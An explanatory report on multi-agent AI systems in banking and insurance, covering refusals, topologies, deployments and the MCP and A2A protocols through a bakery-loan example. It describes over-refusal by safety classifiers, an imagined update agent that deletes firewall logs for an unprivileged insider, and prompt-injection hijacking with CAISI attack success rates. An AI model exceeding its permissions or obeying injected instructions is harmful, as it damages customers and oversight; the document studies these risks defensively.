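# Messages, Refusals and Failures in Multi-Agent AI Systems in Finance, Healthcare and Other Regulated Work

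## What a multi-agent system is, and the ways it can say no

A multi-agent AI system is a set of programs, each running on a large language model, that split a task among themselves and exchange messages to complete it. Banks, insurers and hospitals are beginning to use such systems for work that a clerk, an analyst and a compliance officer would otherwise share. Much of that work involves refusing requests, such as a loan application from someone who cannot repay or a stranger's request for somebody's medical records. But the software can also stop for reasons unrelated to the case, such as an expired password or an overloaded server, and the customer may see the same message either way.

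### Agents, tools and orchestrators

A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word in a sequence. By itself it only produces text. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as such a model plus "scaffolding", software that turns the model's output into actions, feeds observations back to it and connects it to tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, distinguishes agents from workflows in its guide *Building effective agents*. The model in an agent chooses each step as it goes, while a workflow follows an order fixed by code written in advance. Everyday usage is looser, and some of Anthropic's customers call both agents.

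An agent acts on the world through tool calls. A tool is any function that the surrounding program can run, such as a database query or an outgoing email. According to Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the model writes a structured request that names the tool and its inputs and then stops, the program runs the tool and returns the result, and the model continues. The cycle repeats until the model stops for a reason other than requesting a tool. Because the program, not the model, runs the tools, it holds the passwords and can block a call no matter what the model has written.

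In a common multi-agent arrangement, an orchestrator divides a task, assigns the parts to sub-agents and assembles their results, though agents can also be arranged in chains or meshes. Reid and colleagues point out that sub-agents generally do not see the whole task. A sub-agent that receives a questionable request therefore has little context for judging it. They also warn more broadly that agents that are each safe alone may not be safe together, because one agent's output becomes another's input and errors can compound.

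### A constructed example: the bakery loan

In this hypothetical case, a bakery asks a bank for a loan of 80,000 dollars to replace its ovens. The bank uses five agents to handle small-business applications.

| Agent | Task | What it can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Divides the application into parts, assigns them and collects the results | The other four agents |
| Intake agent | Reads the form and the uploaded documents and extracts names and figures | The applicant's files |
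| Credit-analysis agent | Estimates whether the bakery can repay | Credit-bureau reports and the bank's scoring model |
| Sanctions-screening agent | Compares the owners' names with official lists of people and firms that the bank may not deal with | The sanctions lists |
| Decision agent | Drafts an approval, a decline or a referral to a human loan officer, with reasons | The bank's loan records |

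The bank runs all the agents except the sanctions-screening agent, which an outside company runs. When all goes well, the intake agent extracts the bakery's turnover and the names of its two owners. The orchestrator sends the turnover to the credit-analysis agent and the names to the sanctions-screening agent, then passes both results to the decision agent. Passing a task or a result from one agent to another is called a hand-off.

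Anthropic advises developers to choose the simplest design that works, and a bank could build most of this as a fixed workflow. In this example, the bank wants an orchestrator that can adapt, for example when two months of statements are missing or an owner has recently changed her name.

The bank also places guardrails around its agents. A guardrail is a separate check that allows or blocks an agent's input, output or action. It can be a simple list of forbidden actions or a second model. Anthropic reports that using one model instance to answer and another to screen tends to work better than having a single call do both, though it gives no figures. In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national cyber agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommend several layers of guardrails, from fixed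 rules to specialised classifiers. They also suggest having a secondary agent compare each new task with policy before anything runs.

One reason for this checking is prompt injection, in which someone places text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. Whoever uploads the bakery's bank statement can edit the file first. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), traces the weakness to the design of current agents, which combines the developer's trusted instructions and outside data into one input with no firm boundary between them. An instruction inserted in the statement may therefore steer the intake agent, whose output then goes to the other agents.

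CAISI measured the effect on agents running a Claude model from October 2024, in simulated settings that included an office workspace and a bank. In the workspace, the strongest previously known attack succeeded in 11% of trials, while attacks that testers developed against that model succeeded in 81%. The average success rate across five malicious tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each to 80% with 25. Repeated attempts matter because an attacker who can submit one loan application can probably submit several. The model is two years old, so these percentages don't describe current systems, but a low success rate for old attacks is still weak evidence of safety.

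### Four events behind one message

Suppose the bakery's owner logs in the next morning and reads that the bank could not process her application. Four different events could have led to that message, and each calls for a different next step.

A model may have refused. A refusal is a model's decision not to carry out a request, usually for reasons of safety or policy. Perhaps someone asked the credit-analysis agent to recalculate the bakery's income without its three worst months, and the model declined. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms that a refusal can take at this one provider:

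- When a safety classifier intervenes, the response carries a machine-readable marker, "refusal", with a policy category and an explanation.
- When the input fails a validation or copyright check, the program receives an error code in the 400 range.
- When the model itself declines, it simply writes so in ordinary prose.

The classifier is technically a guardrail, but Anthropic returns its verdict as a refusal, and the receiving program has to treat it as one. The refusal arrives with HTTP code 200, the web's ordinary signal for success, and Anthropic warns developers that monitoring that only counts errors will miss it. Batch jobs also return refused requests among the successes.

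Or the sanctions-screening agent may have sent a rejection, a formal protocol message declining the task. Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard by which agents find one another and delegate tasks, has a task state for this. Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a technical reference for A2A tasks, defines "rejected" as the state of a task that the agent has decided not to perform, either at the outset or later, because it "can't or won't proceed". A separate state, "failed", marks a task that finished with an error. A rejection can therefore mean that the agent is unable to do the task or unwilling to do it. If the outside company does not screen partnerships, the bank should find another screening service, but if the company has a policy against the request, sending it elsewhere may be a mistake. The "rejected" state alone does not show which reason applies, so the orchestrator depends on whatever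 explanation comes with it.

A third possibility is a denied permission, which involves no judgement by any model. For example, the credit-analysis agent asks the bureau for an owner's personal credit file, but the bank's login covers only business reports, so the bureau's server rejects the request. Under the 2025 text of the A2A specification, servers should return the standard web code 401 if the caller has not proved its identity, or 403 if it lacks the right to make the request.

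Such a denial need not be final. In A2A's *Life of a Task*, a task that needs further authorization is "interrupted", like one that awaits more input, whereas a rejected or failed task has ended. According to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), under version 1.0 of the standard the authorization request travels back along the delegation chain, the series of hand-offs that brought the task to the agent, until it reaches someone who can decide. The specification deliberately leaves open what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts and how it is revoked. AGNTCY promotes identity software to fill that gap, so it has an interest in stressing it. Still, a bank would want to know these things before an employee approves an agent's request for a personal credit file.

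The last possibility is the dullest: something broke. The bureau's server was down, or the bank had exceeded its quota of requests, or the decision agent reached its length limit and the letter ended in mid-sentence. A technical failure like this reflects nobody's judgement of the bakery, and trying again, with a higher limit for the letter, will often cure it. (Failure also includes a task that an agent completes wrongly. That kind produces no "no" at all, which makes it harder to catch.)

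HTTP status codes are not enough to tell these events apart. Codes in the 400s cover a copyright check at Anthropic (400), a missing permission (403) and an exceeded quota (429), while a classifier's refusal comes back with a success code. An orchestrator that retries every error and accepts every success will keep resending some requests that will be blocked again, and will record some refusals as finished work, such as a credit analysis.

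### Refusals that should not happen, and refusals that should

An over-refusal is the mistaken refusal of a legitimate request. For example, bakers use ammonium bicarbonate as a raising agent, but a safety classifier might see it on a bakery's invoice and mistake the purchase for something harmful. From outside, an over-refusal looks like a correct refusal, because both carry the same marker and the explanation can sound equally confident.

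An over-refusal can also lead the model to refuse later requests. Anthropic tells developers to prevent this by removing or rephrasing the turn that triggered the refusal, or by clearing the conversation. In the bakery's case, one invoice could block the entire credit analysis. Anthropic's other remedy is to send the refused request to a different Claude model, which it says usually responds. This allows a good deal of legitimate work to continue, but the second model may also answer a request that the first rightly refused. A bank that turns on automatic retries should know that it is accepting this risk.

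Refusals create two opposite risks. The system may drop a refusal it should have kept and do something harmful or forbidden, which is a loss of safety. It may also refuse when it shouldn't, which stops legitimate work. Security specialists call this a loss of availability, or a denial of service when someone causes it deliberately.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the first risk with an imagined update agent that can write to any file on a company's devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. It does both, although the insider does not belong to the privileged IT group. Either a refusal by the model or a denied permission would have saved the logs. The agencies rightly blame the permissions, because a permission check does not depend on how innocently someone words the request. In a multi-agent system, the wording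 may also come from another agent, and the update agent may not see the insider who started the request.

Making any single check stricter stops more of the requests it should stop, but also more legitimate requests. The agencies say that, by default, an agent in an uncertain situation should stop and refer the matter to a human reviewer. They rank resilience, reversibility and containment of risk above efficiency. This is clearly right for deleting firewall logs, because keeping the logs for a few more days harms nobody.

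### What regulation adds

In banking and medicine, waiting often harms someone. If the bakery's quote for new ovens expires while its application sits in a review queue, the owner loses the quote even though no one decided against her. A patient whose referral stalls can get sicker. Financial and health rules set deadlines for many such decisions, and an agent's wait for authorization doesn't pause them. The rule "when in doubt, stop" is therefore safe only if a person picks up the case in time.

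Regulated firms must also give reasons for their decisions and keep records of them. The agencies describe another hypothetical case, in which several agents approve payments together and an error gets through. Planning, retrieval and execution agents each make part of the decision, and each keeps part of the log. Investigators struggle to establish which component went wrong, explain the outcome or demonstrate compliance. Running the case again may not help, because an agent can act differently when given the same prompt again.

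The same problem arises when the answer is no. If the bank's log records only that the bakery's application "did not complete", the bank cannot tell whether its system rejected the owner's credit, lacked a login or had an outage. A letter citing insufficient income would be false if the cause was a missing login or an outage, and the owner might spend months repairing accounts that were not the problem.

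The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agentic AI only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A loan decision based on personal credit files is hard to describe as either. A bank that followed the advice strictly might let agents sort the bakery's paperwork but would leave the decision to the loan officer.

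## How the agents are arranged

A loan officer making the final decision on the bakery's application needs to know when one of the agents refuses to do its part. Whether she finds out depends on which agents can send messages to which. Researchers call this the system's topology and describe it as a directed graph, a set of points joined by arrows.

### The notation

Each agent is a point, or node. An arrow, or edge, runs from agent *a* to agent *b* if *b* sees what *a* writes, the convention in both *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) and *Topology Matters* (2025). "Sees" means only that the software places the text in the model's input. If *V* is the set of agents and *E* the set of edges, the system is the graph *G* = (*V*, *E*), and every agent has two sets of neighbours:

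- In(*a*) = {*b* ∈ *V* : (*b*, *a*) ∈ *E*}, the agents that *a* hears from.
- Out(*a*) = {*b* ∈ *V* : (*a*, *b*) ∈ *E*}, the agents that *a* sends to.

News of a refusal by *a* can reach *b* only if a path of edges leads from *a* to *b*. If the path runs through other agents, each of them has to pass the news on. If every agent waits for messages from all the members of its In set before it acts, an agent that sends nothing stalls every agent downstream of it. The graph doesn't show whether agents wait indefinitely or carry on without the missing message after a time limit.

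### The main arrangements

| Arrangement | Which agents see the whole task | Which agents can stop it | Whose silence halts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | The first; later ones only if the full record travels with the task | Any agent, for all that come after it | Any agent's |
| Tree | The one at the top | The one at the top; a middle agent can stop its own branch | The top agent's |
| Central orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator | The orchestrator's, and that of any sub-agent it must wait for |
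| Fully connected group | All of them | None alone, unless the rules give it a veto | Nobody's, unless each round waits for everyone |
| Debate with a judge | All of them | The judge | The judge's, and usually either debater's |
| Vote | All of them | A majority | Nobody's, if the count can close without a missing vote |

In a chain, each agent hands its result to the next. *ST-EVO* (2026) places the research frameworks MetaGPT and ChatDev in this class. In the strict form, an agent sees only its predecessor's output, but many systems called chains pass along more. In the *COOP$^2$* (2026) chain, each agent waits for the previous speaker and then broadcasts to all the agents after it. Broadcasting lets the last agent read an early refusal in its original words instead of relying on what the agents in between repeat.

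In a tree, a chief agent splits the task among agents below it, which may split their parts again. Instructions pass down the tree and results pass back up. A refusal at the bottom therefore has to pass through every agent in between to reach the chief, and any of them may work around it without telling the chief.

The central orchestrator arrangement is a tree with one level, often drawn as a star. The orchestrator sends tasks to sub-agents, and they send back results. Reid and colleagues describe the orchestrator as a single point of control that tracks the state of the whole job, and they warn that its weaknesses become bottlenecks for the whole system. If it splits the task badly or picks the wrong specialist, the sub-agents' work suffers. A sub-agent can also cause delays. In the centralised version that *COOP$^2$* tested, the leader messages all its followers and waits for their replies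 before it plans, so one missing reply is enough to stall the plan.

In a fully connected group, every agent receives messages from every other agent. *HyperAgent* (2025) notes that this allows unrestricted communication but with high overhead. Five agents need 4 edges in a strict chain, 8 in a star with two-way traffic and 20 in a complete graph, and a model has to process the text that arrives along each edge. Every agent can see a refusal, but none is responsible for acting on it.

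Reid and colleagues describe a looser, decentralised arrangement that may suit large firms better. Each department runs a long-lived agent for its own work, and the agents find one another when their work overlaps. No agent starts with a complete record of the network. A bank that lets its credit, fraud and customer-service departments each buy an agent could end up with this arrangement without planning it.

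Debate and voting systems are meant to check answers. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) built several, each with three agents and three rounds. In the debate, two agents took opposing sides and a judge decided whether another round was needed. In the voting system, each agent answered alone, read the others' answers, revised its own over three rounds and then cast one vote, which could be for its own answer. A consensus version instead stopped once half the agents agreed.

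Chun and Ahmed also classified the messages agents wrote to each other in 41,330 recorded discussions of mathematics, general-knowledge and programming questions. Most messages contained an answer, reasoning, or both. Verification was much rarer and depended on the arrangement. It appeared in about 30% to 44% of messages in the debates, but in less than 10% in the groups that shared and revised their answers. All the agents ran on two mid-sized open models and used no tools, so the figures for a bank's agents could be quite different. None of the five categories (answer, reasoning, verification, reference to another agent, and "unchanged") covers refusals. That is reasonable for a study of maths problems, but it means the percentages don't show how often one agent tells another that it won't do something.

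### Frameworks and changing graphs

Developers usually build these systems with a framework, a software library that handles the message passing. In LangGraph, the developer defines the nodes and edges directly. CrewAI offers a sequential process and a hierarchical one with a manager agent. *ST-EVO* lists AutoGen both as a star and among general graphs, while Reid and colleagues cite it for swarms that assemble themselves around a task. These descriptions can all be right because AutoGen supports several arrangements. A bank examiner therefore needs to know more than the name of the framework to determine who can stop a payment.

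Some systems also alter their graph as they run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several of these research designs, including DyLAN, which varies the participating agents with each query, and AgentPrune, which cuts links it finds redundant to reduce text processing. The paper says such work mainly aims to improve performance and efficiency. Optimising for these alone is worrying for a regulated firm, because a link from a compliance agent that nearly always approves will look redundant in most cases, but the firm needs that link when the agent refuses.

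### Connections that the diagram leaves out

Two agents can affect each other without exchanging messages, for example through shared memory. If the intake agent writes "owner's identity confirmed" in a common notebook and the decision agent reads it a week later, the two are connected even if no diagram of the system shows a link. Researchers treat a "shared message pool" as a separate arrangement, but in practice a pool often underlies another one. According to iTnews' *Suncorp turns to multi-agent AI for business transformation*, the Australian insurer Suncorp is building a common layer of context memory, monitoring and reusable agents for all its agents to draw on. This saves a great deal of duplicated work, but it also means that a wrong entry, or a note that a customer's request was refused, can turn up in the work of agents that had nothing to do with the original case.

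Shared guardrails also connect agents, because they can stop many of them at once even if they carry no information between them. Gradient Labs' *The Largest-Known AI Agent Deployment In Banking* (2026), a vendor's account of an unnamed European bank, describes one set of guardrails that screens every customer-service conversation before and after the agent replies, with nine million checks run so far. If a bank put its five loan agents behind similar guardrails, and an update made the guardrails treat bakery chemicals as dangerous, several agents would stop on the same application. Someone reading the logs might mistake this for several independent judgements that something was wrong with the bakery.

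### The bakery loan in two arrangements

Suppose one of the bakery's owners recently changed her name. The bank asks the outside company's screening agent to check both names, and the agent's model refuses because it mistakes the request for an attempt to dig into a private person's past. This is an over-refusal that a person could clear up in a minute.

In a strict chain there is no orchestrator. The application goes from the intake agent to the credit-analysis agent, the screening agent and finally the decision agent. The decision agent receives the screening agent's refusal and can refer the case to the loan officer. The intake agent holds the document that proves the change of name, but it never receives the refusal because the chain has no link back to it. If the screening agent sends nothing, the decision agent waits, and the two earlier agents have already finished and have nothing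 to report.

The chain also requires anything the decision agent needs from the earlier agents to pass through the screening agent, so the outside company would receive the owners' credit analysis in order to forward it. Moving the screening agent earlier in the chain would reduce this problem, but the credit-analysis agent would then receive the refusal first. The decision agent would receive it only if the credit-analysis agent included it in its own message.

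With a central orchestrator, the refusal goes only to the orchestrator. This is better for the owner, because the orchestrator can fetch the document from the intake agent and ask again with an explanation, or send the case to the loan officer. Meanwhile, the credit-analysis agent carries on and may pull a credit report for a stalled application. The decision agent receives only what the orchestrator passes to it. If it gets a good credit result and no mention of the screening, it may draft an approval for people nobody has checked against the sanctions lists.

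The chain delivers the refusal to the agent that decides but not to the agent that could fix the problem, while the orchestrator can send it to both or to neither. A simple improvement is to add a direct link from the screening agent to the decision agent. *Topology Matters* compares six arrangements, one of which adds similar links to a star by joining the outer agents in a ring. A bank would need only the one link, plus a rule that the decision agent drafts nothing until it receives a screening result over that link.

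### What banks and insurers run

Most public accounts of multi-agent systems in regulated firms come from the firms themselves or their suppliers, and few give enough detail to draw the graph. Capital One, a large American bank, has given enough for its Chat Concierge, which helps people shop for cars on dealers' websites. Capital One's *Driving the future of car buying with agentic AI* calls it the bank's first multi-agent tool. One agent talks with the customer, another makes a plan, a third simulates the plan to check it against the bank's rules, and a fourth explains the plan to the customer. Unlike the bakery's chain, this one has an edge leading back, because the checking agent can reject a plan. A Capital One executive told VentureBeat that the checking agent then returns the plan to the planning agent with its assessment of where the problem lies, and the two agents repeat this until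 a plan passes.

Chat Concierge is in production, where it compares vehicles and books test drives. The bank's head of enterprise AI told Fortune (2025) that the bank wanted to start with low-risk uses, and the executive's account doesn't cover lending decisions.

In July 2025, the insurer Allianz launched Project Nemo in Australia to handle claims of up to 500 Australian dollars for food spoiled in power cuts. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes seven agents. A planner starts the work, a cyber agent watches over data security, and others check coverage, check the weather, look for signs of fraud and calculate the payment. An audit agent then summarises all their decisions for an employee, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish their part in less than five minutes, and Allianz reports an 80% cut in the time to process and settle a claim. According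 to Emerj, the planner also tracks the state of each claim, which makes Nemo similar to the central-orchestrator arrangement. The audit agent is a sensible addition because it gives refusals a second route to a human, provided that it records them. Insurance News calls the system a pilot, while Allianz writes of going live. Both descriptions seem fair, since the system handles real claims but only of one small kind in one country.

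The closest real system to the bakery example belongs to DBS, Singapore's largest bank. After a pilot with 150 employees, DBS began rolling out a set of specialised agents to about 1,500 relationship and credit-risk managers, according to finews.asia's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI to 1'500 Bankers*. The agents perform more than 70 tasks and write the first draft of a credit memo, the document that supports a request to lend. The borrowers are large and mid-sized companies, unlike the bakery, according to WealthBriefingAsia's *DBS Keeps Agentic AI Story Bubbling* (2026). The bankers revise the draft and can send the agents back for more research. Neither article explains how the tasks connect, or whether a banker can tell from the draft that one of them didn't run.

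BNY, an American bank that holds and moves assets for other institutions, reports larger numbers that are harder to interpret. PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) gives roughly 140 "digital employees" in April, and an executive quoted in The Daily Upside's *Agentic AI Arrives in Advisor Offices* gives 160. These agents are in production and have human managers. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) describes one that reads a client's question about a late transfer, finds the records and drafts a reply, which a manager reviews before it goes out. The counts don't show that BNY has a multi-agent system, because agents that each report to a person and never to one another would be separate systems.

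A Suncorp executive described the insurer's plans for agents at an industry conference. iTnews' *Suncorp to have AI agents in insurance claims process* reports that voice agents already take some claims by telephone and that about five more agents were due to go live later that month. Suncorp keeps the stages of a claim in a fixed workflow and uses agents for individual steps. It wants a person to review every claim that an agent would reject. Allianz has a person decide every payout, which also catches claims that the agents wrongly approve. Suncorp's approach would take less staff time and still protect customers from wrongful rejections, but it would rely on other controls to catch wrongful approvals.

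Much of the remaining news consists of announcements. Goldman Sachs said in February 2026 that agents running on Claude would soon handle trade accounting and vet new clients, but it gave no start date, according to Portfolio's *AI-ügynökökkel támad a Goldman Sachs* (2026). Allianz and Anthropic are developing agents for motor and health insurance, according to FinAi News' *Allianz, Anthropic partner to expand AI use in insurance*. The Paypers' *b1BANK and Covecta deploy agentic AI across banking workflows* reports that the American lender b1BANK expected its supplier's agents for deposit and loan operations to go live within eight weeks of signing the contract.

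Industry-wide estimates of AI adoption depend on what is measured. Cognizant's *Scaling AI in banking*, a consultancy's blog post, cites University of Cambridge research in which 52% of financial institutions were "actively adopting" agentic AI. American Banker's *Unpatched AI flaw poses risk to banking sector* cites the consultancy Capgemini's estimate that fewer than 10% of banks run AI of any kind on critical production work. Both figures could be right if most adopters are still testing agents or using them for noncritical jobs like booking test drives. Neither figure distinguishes single agents from groups of agents that pass work to one another, so the number of banks running multi-agent systems remains unknown.

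## How agents exchange messages: MCP and A2A step by step

An arrow between two agents shows that text passes from one to the other, but not what format the text is in. When one company writes all the agents, its developers can choose any format. Programs from different companies need a protocol, which is an agreed set of message formats and rules for using them. Two steps in handling the bakery's application involve another company. The credit-analysis agent gets a report from a credit bureau, and the orchestrator sends the owners' names to a screening agent that another company runs.

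Two open standards cover this work. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data, so the bank could use it to reach the credit bureau. The bank needs Agent2Agent (A2A) for the sanctions check, which it delegates to another company's agent. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of A2A, describes a typical system in which an orchestrator queries the firm's own databases through MCP and delegates specialised work, such as a compliance review, through A2A.

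### MCP: an agent and its tools

Without a shared standard, developers have to write a separate connector between each AI application and each tool it uses. A bank with 5 agents and 8 outside services could need 40 connectors. With MCP, each agent and each service needs only one, for a total of 13.

MCP has three roles. The host is the program that runs the agent. For each outside service, the host creates a component called a client to handle the connection. The server is the program at the other end that offers tools or data, and here the credit bureau would run it. According to the MCP architecture description, the host controls which connections its clients may open and enforces the rules on security and consent.

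Lotfi and colleagues list three things that a server can offer:

- Tools are functions that the agent can run, such as a search for a company's credit report.
- Resources are read-only data, such as the bureau's guide to its score codes.
- Prompts are reusable templates, such as standard instructions for summarising a report.

The messages follow JSON-RPC 2.0, a general convention for asking another program to run a named function, or method. JSON is a text format made of labelled values. Each request has an identifier, a method name and usually some parameters. The response contains either a result or an error.

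### One tool call, from request to result

Suppose the credit-analysis agent needs the bakery's business credit report. The client first sends a `tools/list` request. For each tool, the server returns a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The host adds these descriptions to the model's input so the model can choose among the tools.

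Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that covers tool calls, allows a server to vary its list of tools according to the caller's permissions. The bank's login covers only business reports, so the bureau could leave the search for personal credit files off the list. The model would then never request an owner's personal file, and the log would contain no denial. A loan officer who wonders why the personal file is missing would have to compare the list with the bureau's full catalogue.

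The model chooses the business search and writes the inputs, and the client sends a request like this one:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 2,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_business_credit_report",
    "arguments": { "company_id": "B-20417", "months": 24 }
  }
}
```

The `id` lets the client match the reply to the request. The `name` identifies the tool, and `arguments` holds the inputs the model wrote. A real request also has a `_meta` block, which gives the protocol version and the features the client supports.

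*Tools* recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host ask for confirmation before sensitive operations. An agent can comply with the standard without following either recommendation. A bank that handles thousands of applications won't have an employee confirm every credit search, though it could reasonably have one confirm every payment.

The server must validate the inputs, check the caller's access and limit the rate of calls. If the call passes these checks, the server runs the search and returns a result containing the text of the report. The result can also include structured content, which consists of labelled values such as the credit score. The client can check these values against a schema that the server published in advance. The host then adds the result to the model's input.

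The server reports errors in one of two ways. If the request itself is faulty, for example because it names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error instead of a result. If the tool fails, perhaps because of a date in the wrong format, an outage or a broken business rule, the server returns an ordinary result with the field `isError` set to true. The client should pass tool errors to the model, which can often correct the input and try again. The client may also pass on protocol errors, but the model is less likely to be able to fix them.

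This division is sensible, but it can cause monitoring to miss errors. In the specification's own example of a tool error, the `resultType` field is still "complete". A program that checks only that field would count a failed credit search as a finished one, much as it would miss a classifier's refusal that arrives with a success code.

A server can also reply that it needs more information. If two bakeries have similar names, the bureau's server might return the result type "input_required" with a question about the registered address. The client collects the answer and resends the original call with the answer and a new `id`.

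### What changed in July 2026

MCP versions are named by date, and the current one, 2026-07-28, replaced the November 2025 version. The release announcement calls the new "stateless" core the highlight (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Previously, a client and a server first exchanged identifying information, and the server could keep track of the session that followed. Now each request carries everything needed to process it, so any copy of a server can answer it.

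To connect several calls, a server can return a handle, a reference number that the model must include in later calls. The handle should not grant access by itself. *Tools* advises servers that require a login to check the caller's rights on every call, so a model that obtained another customer's handle should still get nothing.

The new version also puts the method and the tool's name in the headers of each web request. A gateway (a program that inspects traffic at the edge of the bank's network) can read them without opening the message, so the bank could block every call to `send_payment`, whichever agent sent it.

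According to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026), if a connection breaks before the response arrives, the response is lost and the client must send the request again under a new identifier. Repeating a credit search does little harm, but repeating a payment request could cause a second payment, because the server may already have paid when the connection broke. Developers of payment tools should therefore require a payment reference in the inputs, so that the server can recognise a repeated request.

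### A2A: handing a task to another agent

In A2A, a client agent delegates a task to another agent, the remote agent, which carries it out. For the sanctions check, the bank's orchestrator is the client agent and the other company's screening agent is the remote agent.

*A2A v1.0*, a developer guide (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the standard to four objects. An Agent Card describes an agent and how to reach it. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state. A message contains instructions, questions or progress reports, and an artifact contains what the task produced. Messages and artifacts consist of parts, each of which contains text, a file, a link to a file or structured data.

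The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* makes "opaque execution" a guiding principle, meaning that the remote agent doesn't have to reveal its plans, memory or tools. This makes cooperation between companies much easier, because the screening company can protect its methods and replace its model without requiring changes from its customers. However, the bank can't see how the agent reached its answer, and it can't confirm through A2A that the agent searched the right sanctions lists, or any at all. To check that, the bank would need audit rights in its contract with the company.

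### The sanctions check in six stages

Lotfi and colleagues divide an A2A interaction into discovery, authentication, initiation, task execution, interruption and termination. The following exchange shows all six stages for the bakery loan, with invented values and shortened messages. One owner, Jane Smith, was called Jane Jones until this spring.

In the discovery stage, the orchestrator fetches the screening agent's Agent Card, a file called `agent-card.json` at a fixed path on the company's website. A client can also get a card from a registry or have its address set in advance. These fields matter most to the orchestrator:

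| Field in the Agent Card | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Sanctions Screening Agent | Identifies the agent to people |
| `skills` | Screen people and firms against sanctions lists | Helps the orchestrator decide whether the agent suits the task |
| `supportedInterfaces` | One web address, protocol version 1.0 | Tells the orchestrator where and in what format to send messages |
| `capabilities` | Streaming and push notifications | Lists the ways the agent can report progress |
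| `securitySchemes` | OAuth 2.0 | States how the orchestrator must log in |

The screening company writes the card itself, and a digital signature is optional. The card is therefore more like an advertisement than a licence, so the bank should choose the company before its orchestrator reads the card.

Next, the orchestrator authenticates using OAuth 2.0, a common method for giving a program limited access. It obtains a token and attaches it to every web request. The token is sent outside the A2A message and covers only the connection between these two agents. If the screening agent delegated part of the work to a third agent, it would log in there under its own identity, not the bank's.

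The orchestrator then starts the task by calling the `SendMessage` method with these fields:

| Field in the request | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `message.messageId` | msg-01 | Identifies the message and can help the agent spot a duplicate |
| `message.role` | ROLE_USER | Marks a message from the client, even when the client is a program |
| First part, `text` | Screen both owners against current sanctions lists | Gives the instruction |
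| Second part, `data` | The owners' names and dates of birth | Supplies the details in a form that software can check |
| `configuration.returnImmediately` | true | Requests a reply now instead of at the end of the task |

The request contains no task identifier because the remote agent has to create it. The agent replies with a task that has the `id` task-71, the `contextId` ctx-9 and the state `TASK_STATE_WORKING`. The context groups related tasks, so the bank could later also screen a guarantor of the loan under ctx-9. If the request had been a simple question, the agent could have replied with only a message, and the orchestrator would have had no task to follow.

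During execution, the screening agent uses MCP to search a database of sanctions lists. This time the agent's own program is the MCP host, and the search for Jane Smith looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 14,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "search_sanctions_lists",
    "arguments": { "name": "Jane Smith", "born": "1988-05-14" }
  }
}
```

The server returns a result with `isError` set to false and structured content that reads `{"exact_matches": 0, "possible_matches": 1}`. The possible match is a listed person with the same common name, for whom the list gives several earlier names but no date of birth. Neither the search nor its result goes to the bank. The orchestrator still sees only that task-71 is in progress.

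The agent now interrupts the task by changing its state to `TASK_STATE_INPUT_REQUIRED` and asks for the owner's former names in an attached message. The orchestrator gets the name-change document from the intake agent and sends "Jane Jones" in a new message with the same task and context identifiers. The task returns to the working state, and the screening agent searches again and rules out the match.

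The specification describes this state as a need for "user input", but the user here is the orchestrator, and A2A doesn't require it to consult a person. The bank has to decide which questions its orchestrator may answer alone. Supplying a former name that the applicant has already documented seems fine. If the agent asks whether to disregard the possible match, the question should go to a compliance officer. The bank should also limit the number of rounds, because A2A allows an agent to interrupt a task any number of times, as Lotfi and colleagues point out.

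When the task terminates, the orchestrator can retrieve it in its final form:

| Field in the finished task | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | task-71 | Links the result to the request |
| `status.state` | TASK_STATE_COMPLETED | Shows that the task ended successfully |
| `status.timestamp` | 2026-10-07T09:42:00Z | Records when it ended |
| `artifacts` | Two owners checked, no confirmed matches, lists dated 6 October | Holds the result |
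| `history` | The messages about the former name | Records the exchange, perhaps incompletely |

Under the specification, which separates messages from artifacts, the remote agent may choose which messages to keep in the history, and clients should not rely on messages to deliver critical information. The bank should therefore keep its own copy of the question and the answer if an examiner might later want to know how the bank resolved the possible match.

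A task can also end as failed, canceled or rejected. After any of the four endings, sending another message to the task produces an error, so the orchestrator would have to open a new task. If the bakery withdrew its application halfway through, the orchestrator could request a cancellation, but A2A doesn't guarantee that the remote agent will stop.

### Waiting for the result

The A2A Protocol specification is inconsistent about what `SendMessage` does when a developer leaves out `returnImmediately`. One passage requires the call to return at once, while a later, more detailed one makes it wait by default until the task ends or needs input. Ghumare follows the later passage and suspects this default when an agent's calls time out. Waiting is fine for a check that takes five seconds, but not for one that a human analyst at the screening company has to review.

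For longer tasks, A2A offers three ways to follow progress. One is polling, in which the orchestrator requests the task's state at regular intervals. Polling every ten seconds during a twenty-minute check takes 120 requests, nearly all of which return an unchanged state. But polling works even if the bank's firewall blocks all incoming connections, which it may well do.

With streaming, the orchestrator keeps a connection open, and the remote agent sends each update over it in order. If the connection drops, the orchestrator can subscribe again and will first receive the task's current state, but it may have missed messages sent while it was disconnected.

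Push notifications don't need an open connection. The bank registers a web address, called a webhook, and the remote agent sends updates there. The agent must try to deliver each update at least once, but it may stop trying after repeated failures. The bank's software must check that each notification is for an expected task, and it should handle duplicates.

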